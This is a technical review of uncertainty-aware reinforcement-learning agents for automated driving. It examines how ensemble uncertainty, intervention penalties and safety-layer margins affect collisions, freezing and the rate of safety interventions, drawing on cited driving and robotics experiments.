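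The same applies to a car that the sensors miss. The simulator supplied exact data on every vehicle that was in range and not hidden, and Hoel and colleagues left sensor noise to future work. If a real detector misses an approaching car, the networks receive a description of an empty junction. That input is very familiar from training, so the networks will probably agree that the truck can go.

Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, note that most uncertainty-aware RL assumes accurate observations. They trained agents in CARLA while deleting some vehicles from the agents' overhead image. The agents learned to drive defensively. When the input also included a signal showing which vehicles were missing, they generally finished sooner while still allowing for the risk. But that signal was always correct, and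 a real perception system would have to estimate it.

Networks can also fail to respond to a change in their input. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested three networks that predict what happens when a robot pushes a block. They compared 200 pairs of simulated runs, with each pair identical until something changed in one run. When the floor became slippery, prediction error rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal runs went off in only 2 percent of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13 percent, more than any change to the physics did.

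To find the cause, Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier camera frames with copies of the current one, which removed all information about how the block had been moving. The predictions hardly got worse, so the networks had not been using that information. Friction had been constant in training, and the block had moved only while the robot pushed it, so the networks could predict well without it. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble would not solve the problem, because nothing in the training would lead any of its members to represent a change in friction.

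Their networks differed from Hoel and colleagues' in important ways. There were only three, they had no fixed random parts, and they had much less training than the published model they were based on. Still, the explanation does not depend on the number of networks, and it applies to any condition that engineers keep constant in training.

### How well ensembles detect the unfamiliar

Random priors were meant to make networks disagree more outside their training data, and the idea has some theoretical support. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement in ordinary ensembles reflects the training process rather than gaps in the networks' knowledge. The networks agree wherever training fully determines a prediction, whether or not the data justify it, and elsewhere their disagreement depends on the scale of the random starting weights. The paper makes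 an exception for ensembles whose training is anchored to a suitable prior. The fixed networks in EQN serve a similar purpose, but Hoel and colleagues chose the weight β given to them by an informal search.

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness in random priors of this type. On a simple prediction task with data in separate clusters, uncertainty vanished in the gaps between clusters, both for an ordinary ensemble and for one with fixed random networks. The random networks were nearly linear. If the trained part cancels a straight line at both ends of a gap, it can easily cancel it in the middle too, where there are no data. An agent trained only in light and heavy traffic might therefore report little uncertainty in moderate traffic.

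Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the random networks with sums of random cosine waves, which vary more between the clusters, and the uncertainty then grew with distance from the data. But engineers have to choose how quickly the waves vary, and the best choice differed between tasks.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight ways of detecting abnormal conditions while a DQN agent landed a simulated spacecraft. The nine conditions included noisy sensors, a stuck engine and altered dynamics. Ensemble disagreement scored an abnormal moment higher than a normal one 72 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for chance. When set to catch 95 percent of abnormal moments, it also raised an alarm in 64 percent of normal ones. This ensemble predicted the spacecraft's next state instead of Q-values, so the figures may not carry over directly to EQN.

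The best detector in that comparison, which scored 87 percent, compared a prediction with what happened next. A similar check responded to the slippery floor in Khan and Šiljak's experiment. But such a check can raise an alarm only after the event, so a truck that detects ice by braking less than expected may already be too close to stop.

Larger networks may make disagreement less informative. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as networks get wider, as if each large network averaged many small ones. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) finds that separately trained networks of another type made nearly the same predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew.

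Driving experiments give more encouraging results, at least for ranking situations by difficulty. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) reports that a simulated driver failed 14.8 times as often in the most uncertain tenth of cases as in the least uncertain tenth, though it still sometimes failed in the latter. The paper used this signal in training, rewarding some vehicles for making their neighbours more uncertain. On a dataset not used in training, the resulting driver scored 99.12 percent, compared with 97.97 percent for ordinary self-play. Hoel and colleagues had suggested that guiding training might be the more important use of their uncertainty estimates. Errors in the estimates are also less serious there, because a missed case wastes a chance to learn but does not cause a crash.

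High uncertainty often occurs without visible danger. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) examines the 100 most uncertain moments of an end-to-end driver in simulation. The driver was interacting with other road users in 83 of them, and the uncertainty had no clear cause in the other 17. Seven of the 100 involved a collision and nine more involved other unsafe behaviour. In the remaining 84, the driver did nothing obviously wrong.

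Researchers continue to combine ensembles with quantiles. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses both to decide when an agent in training should ask an expert for advice. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) uses both kinds of uncertainty to adjust how much slack a driving controller allows in its constraints.

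### What the experiments did not count

Hoel and his coauthors suggest in all three papers that an agent that estimates its own uncertainty could trigger a safety layer less often. They didn't test this, because the simulated trucks and cars had no separate safety layer. The experiments measured collisions, crossing times and timeouts. The 2020 junction paper also plotted the share of episodes in which the agent's uncertainty check made it use its own fallback action at least once. That share rose as the traffic got faster. A safety layer would apply a different test, such as whether the vehicle could still stop in time, and might have blocked some of the actions that the agent was confident about.

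## Whether uncertainty-aware agents trigger the safety layer less often

An estimate of uncertainty can either add takeovers or prevent them, depending on how the agent uses it. Hoel and colleagues use thresholds that hand control to a backup policy whenever the estimate is too high, and each handover is an extra takeover. An agent can instead use the estimate to avoid risky or unfamiliar situations, for example by slowing down before a blocked view, so that the safety layer has less to correct.

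Counting only the safety layer's interventions can hide whether the agent drives better or another mechanism overrides it first. Suppose the layer intervenes in 10 of 100 junction crossings. Engineers then add an alarm that stops the car in 15 crossings, including 6 of those 10. The layer now intervenes in only 4 crossings, but the alarm or the layer overrides the agent in 19. If the agent had instead learned to approach more slowly and needed the layer in only 4 crossings, the total would be 4 overrides.

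Alarms can hurt driving performance. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* tests Recovery RL, in which a second learned policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of a violation exceeds a threshold. At simulated junctions without traffic lights, the car froze (ran out of time without making enough progress) in 42 percent of runs in ordinary traffic and 47 percent in dense traffic. It still crashed or broke a traffic rule in about 15 percent of runs. Recovery RL responds to estimated risk rather than uncertainty, but AutoAgent0's uncertainty monitor also lowered its driver's success rate.

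### A worst-case check and a penalty for each intervention

The closest test of an agent that triggers the safety layer less often comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. In *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021) simulated a car that crosses or merges at junctions where obstacles hide some of the traffic. Every 0.3 seconds, the agent sets the car's jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to −1.5, 0 or 1.5 m/s³.

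The safety layer simulates the chosen action up to the next decision under worst-case assumptions:

- A hidden car is approaching at the maximum speed from the nearest point the agent cannot see.
- The measured position and speed of each visible car are wrong by three standard deviations of the sensor error. Cars on crossing lanes accelerate to the maximum speed, and the car ahead brakes to a stop.

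The layer accepts the action if the car could then still stop at least 0.5 metres before the crossing lanes, or clear them with at least half a second to spare. Otherwise it carries out an emergency manoeuvre with a jerk of up to 5 m/s³. No policy collided in the evaluation. But this part of the worst-case assumption is guaranteed to hold in the simulation, because the simulated sensor errors never exceed three standard deviations, a limit that real sensors don't have.

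The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for each intervention, which also ends the training run. If it goes now and expects an intervention with probability p, its expected reward is about

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p.

With a discount factor of, say, 0.99 per step, reaching the goal 10 seconds later is worth about 0.72, so the agent should wait if p is above 14 percent. If the penalty were only 0.1, it should wait only if p is above about 26 percent. The size of the penalty largely determines how cautious the agent becomes, even if it has no estimate of its uncertainty.

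Kamran and colleagues trained an ordinary DQN agent and a quantile agent with this reward. The quantile agent maximises the average of the worst fraction α of its possible returns, the same CVaR measure that Hoel and colleagues used. A lower α makes the agent more cautious. Training used a random α in each run, so engineers can adjust the agent's caution without retraining it.

### The ordinary agent did about as well

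The table gives the average crossing time and the interference per run. Interference is the sum of the squared emergency jerks, so it measures how harsh the interventions were as well as how many there were. In the noisy conditions, the standard deviations were up to 2 metres for distance and 4 m/s for speed.

| Policy | No noise, 30% of drivers yield | Noise, 30% yield | Noise, 70% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
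| Rule-based | 7.7 s, 83.6 | 7.8 s, 92.3 | 7.7 s, 103.1 |
| Ordinary DQN | 20.0 s, 10.8 | 21.4 s, 14.2 | 21.3 s, 20.1 |
| Quantile agent, fastest α | 9.8 s, 25.0 | 8.8 s, 43.1 | 9.9 s, 33.3 |
| Quantile agent, gentlest α | 11.7 s, 10.0 | 11.1 s, 25.5 | 12.2 s, 18.8 |

Kamran and colleagues highlight that the quantile agent needs 83 percent less interference than the rule-based policy. Their table shows reductions of 72 to 88 percent for the gentlest setting. But the rule-based policy always takes the fastest action the layer permits, so it often needs an emergency manoeuvre.

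The ordinary DQN agent reduced interference by 80 to 87 percent. The gentlest quantile setting had 7 percent less interference than the DQN agent in the first column, 80 percent more in the second and 6 percent less in the third. The DQN agent had the same penalty but did not estimate the spread of returns, so training with the penalty is enough to explain the headline reduction. It is unclear how much of the reduction is due to the penalty alone, because there was no learned agent without one.

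The quantile agent's clear advantage was that it crossed 8 to 10 seconds sooner than the DQN agent, but even this is hard to attribute to better handling of uncertainty. When α is 1, CVaR is the average return, which a DQN agent also maximises, so the two should drive alike. Yet the quantile agent was fastest at high values of α, while the DQN agent was the slowest of all. Some other difference between the networks or their training may therefore explain much of the gap. Kamran and colleagues also picked the best of ten values of α for each condition, which makes the quantile agent look slightly better than a single fixed setting would.

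The experiment does not give an intervention rate for any policy, and the interference figures cannot be converted into one, because one correction at 5 m/s³ adds as much interference as 25 corrections at 1 m/s³. The figures do set a minimum number of corrections, since no single correction can add more than 25. In the first column, the rule-based policy must have averaged at least 3.3 corrections per run, and the gentlest quantile setting at least 0.4.

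Kamran and colleagues also raised the noise to five times the training level. The safety layer then interfered more with the quantile agent, though lowering α reduced the interference. At every noise level, interference stayed high for the rule-based policy and low for the DQN agent. Part of the increase for the quantile agent may come from the layer itself, because its margins grow with the noise. At standard deviations of 2 metres and 4 m/s, the layer allows for errors of up to 6 metres and 12 m/s, so it rejects actions that it would accept with better sensors.

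### Training with the layer and penalising corrections

Later work supports the view that a penalty can reduce interventions without any estimate of uncertainty. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers for a small quadrotor with a safety layer active. At each step, they subtracted a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

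reward − α‖u_proposed − u_applied‖².

Here α is the penalty weight, not the quantile agent's caution setting. In the wall example, a car 30 metres away at 15 m/s has to brake at about 1.3 m/s². If the agent proposes to hold its speed, the squared correction is 1.7. If it proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the squared correction is 10.9. With α = 0.1, the penalties are 0.17 and 1.09, so the agent learns which proposal was worse, whereas a fixed penalty would be the same for both.

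The penalty matters because many RL methods store the agent's proposed action together with the result of the corrected one. If the agent proposes accelerating towards the wall and the layer safely slows the car, the proposal is stored with a safe result. Without the penalty, the agent has no reason to stop proposing it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that an agent can come to depend on the layer in this way. The PS2-RL quadrotor is an extreme case, as it had no safe runs once its layer was removed.

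In simulation and on a real quadrotor, training with the layer improved performance and reduced chattering, in which the controller repeatedly moves toward a limit and the layer repeatedly corrects it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that an optimal agent trained with the penalty would never need a correction, but say that real training does not guarantee this.

*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) applies these ideas to driving, with a policy that controls many cars at once. Its safety layer checks whether all the cars could still brake to a standstill along their routes without touching. The same check supplies part of the reward in early training, and the layer stays active while the policy is fine-tuned on new maps. The aim is a policy that needs the layer less. In recorded roundabout traffic, the policies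 with the safety layer shortened the median travel time by 14 percent compared with the human drivers, without a collision, so the cars did not stay safe just by waiting. The result depends on every car cooperating and sharing its position, speed and route without delay.

Other methods give the agent more information than a penalty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) adds a training loss that pulls the agent's proposals towards the corrected actions. The system in *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) predicts how much the agent will need the layer later and uses the prediction to guide the agent's driving. This can help because an action may make an intervention necessary several seconds later. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) also warns about dependence and gradually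 reduces a teacher's involvement as the agent improves.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that a policy trained behind a safety layer does not inherit the layer's guarantee. The layer therefore has to stay, however rarely it intervenes.

### Margins that depend on confidence

Engineers can adjust the safety layer instead of the agent, making it stricter when the agent is uncertain and more permissive when it is confident. A group at Tongji University in Shanghai tested this in two papers, using simulated junctions without traffic lights. Both papers use ensembles with fixed random parts, like those of Hoel and colleagues.

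In *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of a trained agent over 600 runs each.

| Safety layer | Successful runs | Frozen runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Fixed margins | 73.3% | 27.8% | 2.8% |
| Margins that depend on uncertainty | 93.2% | 4.7% | 3.7% |

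The adaptive layer kept most of the safety benefit and avoided most of the freezing. The two layers had about 17 and 22 collisions, a difference that could be due to chance.

But the agent's own networks can also override the adaptive layer. Each network scores the agent's action and the layer's correction, and the agent's action goes ahead if enough networks score it at least as high as the correction. The required share rises with uncertainty. If uncertainty is at its 10th percentile, more than 10 percent of the networks must score the agent's action at least as high. With ten networks, two would be enough, even if the other eight scored the correction higher. The layer may therefore have no effect when the agent is wrong but its uncertainty is low.

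The later framework adjusts the margin directly. Let h be the safety margin, with h ≥ 0 inside the safe set. Leaving aside a correction for model errors, the layer requires

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) h(now) − δ,

where λ limits how quickly the car may use up its margin and δ is extra slack that shrinks as uncertainty grows. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* makes δ positive whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile. In most situations, this layer is therefore looser than one with fixed margins, and it becomes stricter only in the most uncertain few percent.

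A positive slack δ breaks the induction proof. Suppose the margin h is 2 and λ is 0.1. With δ = 0, the lowest permitted margins over the next four steps are 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and 1.31, and the margin can never reach zero. With δ = 0.5, they are 1.3, 0.67, 0.10 and −0.41, so the car can leave the safe set in four steps while obeying the rule at every step. Engineers can avoid this by keeping δ at or below zero, so that uncertainty can only add to a margin they have already proved sufficient. The layer would then intervene more often than the fixed one.

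The results show the drawbacks of each choice. The figures are for one of the paper's two barrier functions, and the other gave a similar pattern.

| Version | Frozen, ordinary traffic | Violations, ordinary traffic | Frozen, dense traffic | Violations, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed margins | 86.2% | 4.6% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| Adaptive margins | 3.2% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

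In dense traffic, adaptive margins raised the violation rate from 3.4 to 7.9 percent, but the car with fixed margins hardly drove. Among runs in which the car did not freeze, 29 percent ended in a violation with fixed margins and 8 percent with adaptive margins. The car with fixed margins froze far more often than the one in Yu and colleagues' experiment, probably because its agent had learned to drive under those margins and had seen little except standing still. Neither paper reports how often the safety layer intervened, so neither shows directly whether adaptive margins make interventions rarer.

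The same idea can shape the agent's own estimate of danger. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict safety costs and made it pessimistic mainly where it was uncertain and the predicted cost was high. They report about 40 percent fewer violations. In the task closest to that figure, where a simulated car presses buttons among hazards, the comparison is with an agent that had no safety constraint. Compared with two other safety methods, theirs had a slightly higher safety cost (6.0, against 5.6 and a figure that also rounds to 6.0) but also a higher reward.

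### Setting a margin with conformal prediction

None of these designs explains how many metres of margin a given level of uncertainty deserves. Conformal prediction offers a rule, based on a record of past errors. To choose a margin that will be too small with probability at most ε, engineers sort n past errors by size and take the one at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

Suppose a car predicted another vehicle's position on nine independent occasions and was wrong by 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4 metres. For ε = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the margin is the eighth smallest error, 1.5 metres. If the next error comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten errors, so it has at least an 80 percent chance of being no larger than 1.5 metres. The errors need not follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

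Engineers can also scale the margin with the agent's uncertainty by dividing each past error by the uncertainty estimate made at the time and applying the rule to these ratios. If the eighth smallest ratio is 1.5, an uncertainty estimate of 0.4 metres gives a margin of 0.6 metres, and an estimate of 2 metres gives 3 metres. The 80 percent figure holds even if the uncertainty estimates are poor, but the margins will then be larger than necessary in some situations and too small in others.

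The probability is an average over all conditions. Suppose 95 percent of driving is on dry roads and 5 percent on wet ones. A margin that is large enough 94 percent of the time on dry roads but only 14 percent of the time on wet ones is still large enough 90 percent of the time overall. Engineers can calibrate the margin separately for wet roads, but only if they have enough data and the car can detect that the road is wet.

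Very small values of ε also require a lot of data. For ε = 0.0001, the rule needs at least 9,999 past errors, because with fewer, the required position is past the end of the list. A margin that is too small 1 percent of the time would fail about once every 10 seconds if the car made ten decisions a second. For the margin to cover a whole trip, engineers would have to record the largest error in each past trip and apply the rule to those.

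The guarantee fails when conditions change. If fog doubles every error in the example, the 1.5-metre margin covers only four of the nine. A new safety margin can also change conditions, since a car that drives closer to others will encounter different situations from those in its records. Engineers can enlarge the margin after each failure, but only once the car has already been too close. Conformal prediction is useful for choosing margins in familiar traffic, but it cannot replace a proved minimum for the unfamiliar situations that Hoel and colleagues wanted their agent to recognise.

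### Interventions that create unfamiliar situations

An intervention can put the agent in a situation its training didn't cover. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, studied this with a real robot arm and two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path. The ordinary training demonstrations included obstacles, but never in the arm's way.

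The arm hit the obstacle in every run without a safety layer and in none with one, but with the layer it often failed to finish the task. The table gives the share of 20 runs that succeeded without a collision.

| Model and task | No layer | Layer, ordinary demonstrations | Layer, varied paths | Layer, paths around obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 0% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 0% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
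| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 0% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 0% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The safety layer had pushed the arm away from the paths in the model's training data, and the model could not continue from there. Huang and colleagues solved much of the problem by varying the demonstrations more without adding to their number. In one version, people demonstrated curved paths or paths to one side with nothing in the way. In the other, they showed the arm going over or around an obstacle. Even the demonstrations with nothing in the way helped, because they included positions the arm would reach after an intervention.

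More varied training also made the first model safer without the safety layer, but not safe enough. On the sponge task, it avoided a collision in 80 percent of runs after training on varied paths and in 65 percent after training on paths around obstacles. With unfamiliar obstacles, those figures fell to 50 and 35 percent.

Cars may have the same problem. TransFuser v6, for example, found no safe plan after its safety layer had stopped it. An uncertainty alarm could make this worse if an intervention puts the car in an unfamiliar situation, because the agent's uncertainty then rises and the alarm keeps the backup policy in control. Training with the layer active should reduce this risk, since the agent practises continuing to drive after an intervention.

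### When fewer interventions do not mean more safety

The number of interventions also falls if engineers make the layer less cautious. In the wall example, a layer designed for braking of 8 m/s² instead of 6 can wait until the car is 14.1 metres from the wall instead of 18.75, so it will intervene less often. But as on the wet road, the car will hit the wall if it cannot brake that hard. Kamran and colleagues point out that a layer that relies on very hard braking can wait until the last moment, which makes interventions rare but uncomfortable.

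The reward used to train a safety layer can make it too permissive. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a layer with a fixed penalty for each violation and another that grows with the square of the layer's change to the agent's action. Engineers choose the weights. A larger penalty for changes leads to fewer or smaller interventions whatever agent the layer supervises, so a low intervention count may be due to the weights rather than the agent.

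Timid driving also lowers the number of interventions, since a parked car triggers none. A comparison between agents can therefore reverse depending on whether interference is measured per crossing or per second. In the first column of Kamran and colleagues' results, the gentlest quantile agent had slightly less interference per crossing than the DQN agent (10.0 against 10.8) but more per second of driving (0.85 against 0.54), because the DQN agent spent much longer waiting.

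An agent that needs the safety layer less often may be hardly any safer if it avoids only the cases the layer already handles well. Suppose an agent needs the layer 100 times in a million miles. In 90 of those cases the layer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and in the other 10, which involve objects that are hard to detect, it has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of crashes is 0.1009. If the agent learns to avoid all 90 easy cases, interventions fall by 90 percent but expected crashes fall by less than 1 percent. An uncertainty-aware agent could easily produce this pattern, because it avoids the dangers it recognises but remains confident when neither it nor the layer detects the danger.

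Fewer interventions still give passengers a smoother ride, expose drivers behind to sudden braking less often, and reduce how often the car relies on the layer's assumptions. But an intervention rate needs to be reported with other figures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) assesses a safety layer for robot arms by safety, task success and intervention rate together. For a car, a useful report would include the following.

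| Figure to report | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Interventions per kilometre and per crossing, with their size and duration | A few harsh corrections that replace many mild ones |
| All other takeovers, including uncertainty alarms | An alarm that merely acts before the layer does |
| Travel time and frozen runs | An agent that avoids interventions by waiting |
| The layer's margins and assumed braking | A layer that has become looser |
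| Share of refused actions that would have led to a crash in simulation | False alarms |
| Collisions and near misses without an intervention | Dangers the layer missed |
| Share of trips completed after an intervention | An agent that cannot continue from unfamiliar positions |

To test Hoel and colleagues' suggestion directly, engineers would need to run four agents under the same fixed safety layer, one for each combination of having or lacking an intervention penalty and an uncertainty estimate. They would compare how often the layer intervened at equal travel times, in familiar and unfamiliar traffic. Kamran and colleagues tested two of these agents, both with the penalty, but at very different speeds. Their quantile agent also estimated only the spread of possible returns, not its own lack of knowledge.
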